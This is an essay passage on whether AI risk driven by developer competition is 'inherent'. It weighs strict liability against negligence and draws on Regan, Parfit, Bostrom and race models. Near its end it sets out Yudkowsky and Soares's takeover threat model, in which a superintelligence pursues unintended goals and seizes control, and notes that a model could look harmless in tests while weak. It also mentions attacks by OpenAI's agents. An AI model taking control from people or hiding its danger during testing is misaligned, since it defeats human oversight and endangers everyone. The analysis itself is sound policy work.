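Suppose a carefully built system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $2 million. It would earn its developer $1.5 million, and other people would gain $200,000 from it. Because these gains total only $1.7 million, society would be better off without the system. Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of the harm and releases the system. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $2 million, so it doesn't release the system.

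Strict liability doesn't remove the incentive to race, however. A developer facing the $55 million burden would still skip the precaution, although its victims would receive compensation.

### Should AI development be abnormally dangerous?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI if they accept the evidence that it could cause human extinction. He thinks the risk of catastrophic misalignment or misuse may remain "highly significant" even with reasonable care. He also expects that courts wouldn't reach this result by applying existing law mechanically, because they have not treated software development as abnormally dangerous.

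Weil's case is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. If a model has a dangerous goal that no known test can detect, the danger remains even when all developers and customers are careful. If a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon, a court could repeat the reasoning in the handgun cases and exclude the terrorist from the hypothetical world in which it judges the risk. Because courts also weigh severity, even the 2.5% chance of a global catastrophe from five ideal developers could easily count as highly significant.

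Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon, since few organizations have the computing power. But the 2005 draft of the Third Restatement treats electricity and gas supply as common even where a single company provides them, because the wires and pipes reach most homes. A court could likewise treat AI models as common if a large part of the public uses them. Shavell (2024) wants to abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts every common danger from strict liability. The requirement would also have an odd effect on AI, since more developers could increase the danger while weakening the case for strict liability.

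Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would also drop this requirement for AI. Her main example is a widely used health-care tool that favoured White patients over Black patients when selecting people for extra care. She argues that it may count as abnormally dangerous under the Second Restatement's six factors, though she doesn't want strict liability for every harm from AI. The example is open to Posner's objection, because better design or testing might have removed the bias.

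Henson's insurance proposal bears more directly on competition. She would copy the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each nuclear plant operator to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators share the rest, up to a limit. If five AI developers had to share such costs equally, each would have a financial reason to care about the other four's safety and might welcome inspections of the whole industry. But each would also pay only a fifth of the shared cost of an accident it caused, which could make it less careful.

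The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 drew new attention to strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that nobody can fully remove the danger that advanced models pose to computer systems, and that strict liability would spare juries from having to decide what careful AI research looks like. It might apply to both the company that hosts a model and the person using it. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, while hackers mostly steal data and money.

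Porcaro's main example doesn't fit the doctrine well. He calls the OpenAI attacks a "perfect example" partly because the company tested its model with few safeguards. Under Posner's reasoning, missing safeguards are a reason to sue for negligence. To show that the danger is inherent, Porcaro would need an example of a break-in that happened despite good safeguards.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI, partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. If the system with $2 million of expected harm brought other people $3 million of benefits instead of $200,000, society would gain from its release, but a strictly liable developer would still keep it off the market. A court applying negligence can take those benefits into account.

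He accepts that carelessness in AI development can be hard to prove. When a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong by a person, he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would reduce the advantage of strict liability that Porcaro emphasizes.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers. Karnofsky described similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance. Such checks could be required of every developer before an accident happens, whereas people can usually sue only after one.

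### Reasonable care and ideal care

The tort test assumes reasonable care, which can be less than the best feasible practice that the test for inherent risk assumes. If a precaution costs society $60 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, reasonable care doesn't require it. The danger then remains even when developers take reasonable care, and if it is large enough it can support strict liability. But if the best feasible practice would include the precaution, the risk is still operational rather than inherent. A court can therefore call a danger unavoidable even though a more cautious developer could avoid it at additional cost.

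Courts are also deciding who should pay, and they can refuse to impose strict liability without finding that an activity is safe in practice. Boston found that they usually refuse because they trust negligence law to keep people careful. That assumption was plausible for the spill near Chicago, since inspecting a tank car costs little compared with a lawsuit. It is less plausible for a developer that could lose its lead by testing for six months, or for one whose mistake could do far more damage than the company could pay for.

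## Should a risk that would vanish if everyone acted well be called inherent?

In the example of five developers with independent failures, world risk is 18.5% if all five follow ordinary practice and 2.5% if all five are careful. That difference of 16 percentage points would vanish if everyone acted well, but a developer acting alone could remove at most about 3 of them. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether the 16 points are inherent.

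Some would say that AI risks from competition aren't inherent, since people can change the conditions under which companies compete, while others would say they are, since nobody who builds AI today can escape those conditions. One could also reject both answers until someone states whose conduct could change and what those people have to accept as given.

### People can change the rules of competition

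The argument that competition-driven risk is not inherent has two premises:

- A risk is inherent only if no change in people's conduct or institutions could remove it.
- Competition-driven risk comes from laws, markets and rivalries, which people created and can change.

The ozone treaty illustrates the second premise. Chemical companies went on competing after 1987, but governments gradually stopped them from competing by selling CFCs.

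People who take this view may also worry about fatalism. Officials who believe that nobody can stop a race may give up trying to slow it, and companies may decide that they might as well try to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a similar danger between countries. Many Americans believe that the United States and China are already racing to build superintelligence, but China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race, so American efforts to win could provoke one. The paper recommends that the United States improve AI safety, both on its own and with other countries, and avoid provoking China.

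Calling the risk inherent might encourage fatalism, which is a reason to choose words carefully, but that doesn't make the label wrong. Saying the risk isn't inherent can also mislead. A company might tell the public that good practice removes the risk without mentioning that all its rivals would have to follow good practice too.

The first premise is also too broad. People could remove every AI risk if they stopped building AI, so the premise implies that no AI risk is inherent. Someone who holds this view can repair the premise by counting only feasible changes. But then the argument depends on whether governments could limit AI development in time, which opponents of this view doubt.

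### Nobody who builds AI can remove the rivals

The opposite argument also has two premises:

- A test for inherent risk should keep fixed whatever the people making the decision cannot change.
- No developer or government can end the rivalry in AI before dangerous systems arrive.

If both are true, a test that removes the rivalry describes an option that nobody has.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011), who later built the *Racing to the Precipice* model with Nick Bostrom, thought people could very probably avoid the risks of advanced AI "given abundant time and centralized careful efforts to ensure safety". Developers could then abandon approaches that looked dangerous and use safer ones.

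But they warned that an arms race might not allow such caution. If AI greatly sped up research, a country a few months ahead could soon be many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The winner would get most of the benefit of coming first, while an accident would threaten everyone. They also thought the countries least worried about the danger were more likely to take the lead.

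In their hopeful sentence, one central effort replaces several rivals, is careful, and has plenty of time. Because these three things change together, the sentence doesn't show how much of the safety would come from having no rivals. It is also a judgment, with no experiment or calculation behind it.

On an internet forum about AI safety, one writer quoted this sentence and rejected it. He argued that alignment is impossible, not just difficult, as long as developers compete, because anyone who aligns a system will lose to someone who doesn't. Another participant replied that companies don't knowingly destroy themselves to beat a rival, so racing developers must not believe the race is suicidal and would stop if they were convinced it was. The first writer answered that nobody has to intend extinction, because each shortcut helps a company in the short term and the disaster comes later.

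The forum writer's word "impossible" is too strong. Even the selfish firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back when the danger is high, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose total safety when cutting corners gains them little. His claim would be true only if safety always made a developer lose its position, no lead were ever long enough to allow for it, and no government could require it of everyone. He also believes that a sufficiently intelligent system would get past any safeguard. If so, a developer without rivals would fail too, and competition would not be the reason alignment is impossible.

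### Technologies that are dangerous in the world as it is

A more careful defence of the same position can start from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

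In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly confiscate all the glass and metal, and among millions of people a few would want to destroy a city. Nobody would make such a bomb if everyone acted well, but it would be odd to conclude that the danger had nothing to do with the invention.

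Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

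- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He then distinguishes several ways a technology could be devastating under these conditions and considers whether it would help if one actor became more cautious.

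| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would one actor's extra caution help? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Basically not |
| Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | It may not help much |
| A great many people each do slight damage, and it adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Basically not |
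| A technology has a hidden danger that causes an accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Yes, if careless actors don't soon follow |

Races between AI developers fit the second row best, and gradual disempowerment fits the third. In both cases, most of the danger remains even if one company improves its own conduct.

One of Bostrom's examples is close to the six-month case. He returns to the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and imagines that its builders had calculated a 1% chance of this and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would have feared that Germany might build the bomb first, so they might have tested it anyway.

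If the atmosphere had then caught fire, Bostrom would count this as a failure of incentives. He reserves the last row of the table for bad luck, where the actors would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the dangers. The explosion would be physically the same in both cases, but in the first the actors would have waited if they could have trusted one another to do the same.

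Bostrom's work on the vulnerable world hypothesis supports the argument that rivalry makes a risk inherent, because it describes dangers that are real as long as the world stays as it is. But he thinks the world could change through much stronger policing and global governance, both of which he acknowledges have serious downsides. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says that even if it is, civilization isn't necessarily doomed.

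The claim that nobody can end the rivalry is weak, because one actor can sometimes change a condition that another can't. A company can't create an authority over its rivals, but the American and Chinese governments could together regulate most of the leading developers.

Someone who considers the risk inherent can reply that governments are too slow. Nine years passed between the American ban on most CFC spray cans and the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries took another nine to end nearly all CFC production. If dangerous AI arrives sooner than an agreement could, developers and governments would both have to treat the rivalry as fixed. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on when a system is built. The same technology could pose an inherent risk if built in 2027 but not if built in 2040.

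### When each does the best it can and both fail

It is not even clear what it means for everyone to act well. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The value of the outcome for the world depends on both of them:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
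| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, so the value is 6. If only one of them had pushed, it would have been 0. Each therefore did the best he could given what the other did, but the value would have been 10 if both had pushed.

Neither gains anything at the other's expense, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Pushing the button could stand for a company spending six months on testing. The world does best if both companies test. If only one does, its careless rival takes the lead, which in this version is worse than if neither had tested. Two companies that cared only about the world could both release early, and each could correctly say that being the only one to test would have made things worse.

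Of the two meanings of ideal conduct, only the rule never to cut safety is certain to remove this risk.

Regan wanted a moral theory that would avoid this problem. Under act-utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. Whiff and Poof both obey it when neither pushes, so the best result isn't guaranteed even if everyone obeys. Under a different theory, each person should do their part in the pattern that would be best if everyone joined in. If everyone obeys this theory, the 10 is guaranteed. But Whiff should then push even when Poof won't, and the result is 0.

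Regan looked for a theory whose followers, however many there are, produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He argues that no theory can do this if it only specifies which act to choose. His own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, also includes a way of deciding. Under it, each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how outsiders will behave.

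AI developers would need inspections or other reliable evidence to find out who is willing to cooperate. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor can't show that it is careful. Under Regan's procedure, if four out of five companies were willing to cooperate, they would still look for the best joint plan given what the fifth was going to do. The four might all slow down, or they might pool their safety research while one of them stayed ahead of the fifth.

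### Parfit on what people do together

In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argues that Regan's complicated theory is unnecessary. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, we can say that each acts rightly but that they act wrongly together, because together they had a better option. These claims are consistent, just as several people can each be weak but strong as a group. Parfit thinks that only individuals can deserve blame, so the two can act wrongly together without anyone being to blame.

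By this reasoning, each of the two companies may be doing all it can while the industry fails. In that case, neither company can prevent the loss of 4 points alone, but the two could prevent it together.

Parfit also thinks Whiff and Poof would have little trouble in practice. If Whiff considers Poof equally likely to push or not, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing only 3. Pushing is better whenever Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push. Since both know that 10 is the best outcome, each can expect the other to aim for it.

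They could still fail if they trusted each other too little. If Whiff put the chance that the other would push at 30%, pushing would have an expected value of 3, compared with 4.2 for not pushing. Parfit imagines that a credible joker tells each of them that the other won't push, so neither does. False reports that a rival country is racing could have the same effect, which is close to what Rendall and colleagues fear.

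Real companies face a harder problem than Whiff and Poof, because they don't share a single aim. Parfit examined such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Roughly, he called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if each person achieves the aims it gives them less well when everyone successfully follows it than when nobody does. Self-interest is self-defeating in this sense in the simplest race in *Racing to the Precipice*, because two teams that each follow their own interest end up worse off than if both had chosen total safety.

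Parfit didn't think this refuted self-interest as a guide for one person, because such a guide isn't supposed to work for a group. He thought it was a much more serious fault in a moral code, which is meant for everyone. One of his examples is the belief that parents should put their own children first. In some situations, every child would be better off if the parents helped one another's children.

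A company may have a similar problem if it believes it should build powerful AI first because it trusts itself most. The belief sounds responsible when one company holds it, but if five companies each believe this about themselves, they race, and each becomes less likely to get the safe result it wanted.

The 1988 draft also warns against the opposite mistake. Someone who does their part in the pattern that would be best for everyone can bring about disaster if others don't do theirs. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection to rules that we judge by supposing everyone follows them. If every country disarmed, there would be far less war, but a country that disarms alone may be invaded. Likewise, a rule that would make AI safe if all developers followed it isn't necessarily the best rule for one developer among careless rivals. The objection concerns what that developer should do,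 so the rule is still just as useful for estimating how much risk the whole field could remove.

In *Doing Our “Best”?*, the philosopher Max Khan Hayward argues that altruists who each do their individual best often get worse results than people who reason as a team, and that individual and team reasons are both fundamental. He rejects Parfit's view that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, could keep their advice to individuals unchanged. On Hayward's view, a developer that considers only the difference its own release makes leaves out part of what matters.

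### Full and partial compliance

Political philosophers have a similar debate about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls worked out principles for a society in which everyone complies with them and conditions are favourable. He called this ideal theory, and he thought we need it to understand systematically how to respond to injustice in real societies.

Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, explains why critics find this insufficient. Full compliance tells us who is failing to do their part, but not what the others should do about it. Her examples suggest that no single answer fits every case:

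- A rich woman gives her fair share to the poor, but few others do. She could help many more people at little cost to herself, so she should probably give more.
- A man spends five hours a week campaigning for reform. The cause needs more campaigners, and extra hours from him would achieve little, so his fair share may be enough.
- Another man could protest against the jailing of an activist, but nobody will join him. He would achieve nothing and make enemies, so he may not have to protest at all.

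Valentini tentatively concludes that people should do what is reasonably within their power. The same could apply to a careful AI developer among careless ones. It could share a cheap safety method with everyone, even though that is more than its fair share. It could keep its own models secure without trying to make up for its rivals' poor security. And it might be excused from a long pause if it could show that the pause would change nothing.

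According to Valentini, David Estlund denies that facts about human motivation should limit political philosophy. He argues, roughly, that if selfishness doesn't excuse one person, it doesn't become an excuse when everyone is selfish. By this reasoning, a company can't justify releasing an untested model by showing that any other company would have done the same. But Estlund's argument is about what people ought to do, so it gives us no reason to expect them to do it.

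People who write rules have to plan for disobedience. *Why Strict Compliance?* (May 2021) notes that moral arguments for particular speed limits or workplace safety rules shouldn't presume that everyone will comply. If all drivers complied, traffic police would be unnecessary. Similarly, a plan for AI that assumed every developer was honest would have no need for inspectors, and it could fail as soon as one developer lied.

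### How realistic does the imagined case have to be?

An imagined case can be useful even if it will never happen. Engineers may calculate how far a car would roll without air resistance to learn how much the air slows it down. Imagining a sole ideal developer can similarly show how much danger remains without rivals or careless practices. As Lewontin's argument implies, this doesn't neatly divide the rest of the risk between rivalry and carelessness.

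An imagined case is useful as a goal only if somebody could bring it about, but it doesn't have to be likely. Suppose a government can either make one of the five developers careful, which is certain to succeed, or try to get all five to agree to be careful. Reforming one developer lowers world risk by 3 points. An agreement would lower it by 16, so seeking an agreement is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 19%.

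That calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. If failure made the companies more suspicious and raised world risk from 18.5% to 20%, the attempt would need at least a 26% chance of success. An agreement can therefore be the right thing to work for even if it will probably never happen. But a company deciding whether to release a model next month would be reckless to act as if the agreement already existed.

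### Naming the people who could act

The remaining position is that "inherent" has no complete meaning until someone specifies the actors and their constraints. It also rests on two premises:

- The same technology leaves different amounts of risk depending on whose conduct improves.
- Nothing in the technology tells us whose conduct to improve.

Many ordinary words are relative in this way. Chocolate, in the amounts people usually eat, is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Arguing about whether it is poisonous is pointless without saying to whom and in what amount. Bostrom's definition is also relative, because he calls a technology devastating given a stated condition of the world.

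In the five-developer example, the claim could take any of these forms:

| Who could act | What they have to accept | Inherent risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Four rivals with ordinary practice | 15.5% |
| All five developers | Five separate projects | 2.5% |
| An authority that could combine the projects | The best safety methods now available | 0.5% |

All three figures are correct, and they don't contradict one another.

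One could object that this makes the word "inherent" too convenient. A company will call the risk inherent for a single developer, while its critics will call it avoidable for the industry. Both will be right, so the argument seems to end without settling anything.

The two sides would still disagree about whether rivals would copy a careful company, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether China would join an agreement. Evidence can help settle these questions, but not a dispute in which each side is picturing different people without saying so.

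Whose behavior we should treat as changeable also depends on the decision being made. A company's board can't assume that its rivals will change, but a legislature can change what all the companies under its authority do. If the company tells the legislature that the risk is unavoidable, it is treating its rivals' behavior as fixed when the legislature could change it.

The constraints also have to be explicit. The American tort test covers "all actors", which gives an odd result for guns because it means assuming that criminals behave well too. It would be better to assume that manufacturers and dealers take reasonable care while some buyers still commit crimes. For AI, one might assume that all developers are careful but that some customers are malicious, some governments refuse to cooperate, and nobody knows more about alignment than researchers do today.

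People often leave out such details, and a headline about "inherent AI risk" has no room for them. When the details are likely to be left out, it is clearer to avoid the word "inherent" and say who could reduce the risk and by how much.

### A danger that no builder could avoid

Naming the actors would matter much less if nobody could build the technology safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that if any group, even a careful company without rivals, builds it with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

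Suppose an ideal developer has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe and an ordinary one has a 99% chance. The risk would be 95% with a single ideal developer and almost 100% with five ordinary ones. Competition and carelessness together would account for only 5 points of that risk, compared with 18 of the 18.5 points in the original five-developer example.

For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, several things would have to be true:

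- Developers can't reliably choose a system's goals through training, so a superintelligence would pursue something its makers didn't intend.
- Those goals would give it a reason to take control from people, and it would be able to do so.
- Tests and repairs on weaker systems wouldn't prevent this, and the first serious failure would leave nobody able to try again.
- A careful builder couldn't solve the problem in the time it had, even with help from weaker AI systems.

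The last condition matters most for the choice of actor. If a few more years of research would solve the problem, a developer without rivals could take those years but one in a race could not, so competition would again be decisive. Greenblatt's 7% estimate for a world with strong international cooperation suggests that he rejects this condition.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the third condition is met. Misalignment scores fell during 2025, which shows that developers can repair some faults. But GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in internal safety tests, so improvements don't always carry over to the next model. Neither result comes from a system that could overpower its makers. Shulman and Armstrong warned in 2011 that a system could appear harmless in tests while weak and cause great harm once powerful.

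Shulman and Armstrong were nevertheless optimistic about a careful central effort. They gave their builder abundant time and let it abandon dangerous methods, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that builders keep using methods like today's. Despite seeming to conflict, both claims could be true if the careful builder succeeded by waiting until it had better methods.

Competition would also still affect whether anyone built a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the best practice for every developer is not to build one with present methods. A company that refused on its own would leave its rivals free to try, and as Bostrom observes, caution about a hidden danger helps only if careless actors don't rush in afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement under which governments stop everyone from building one.
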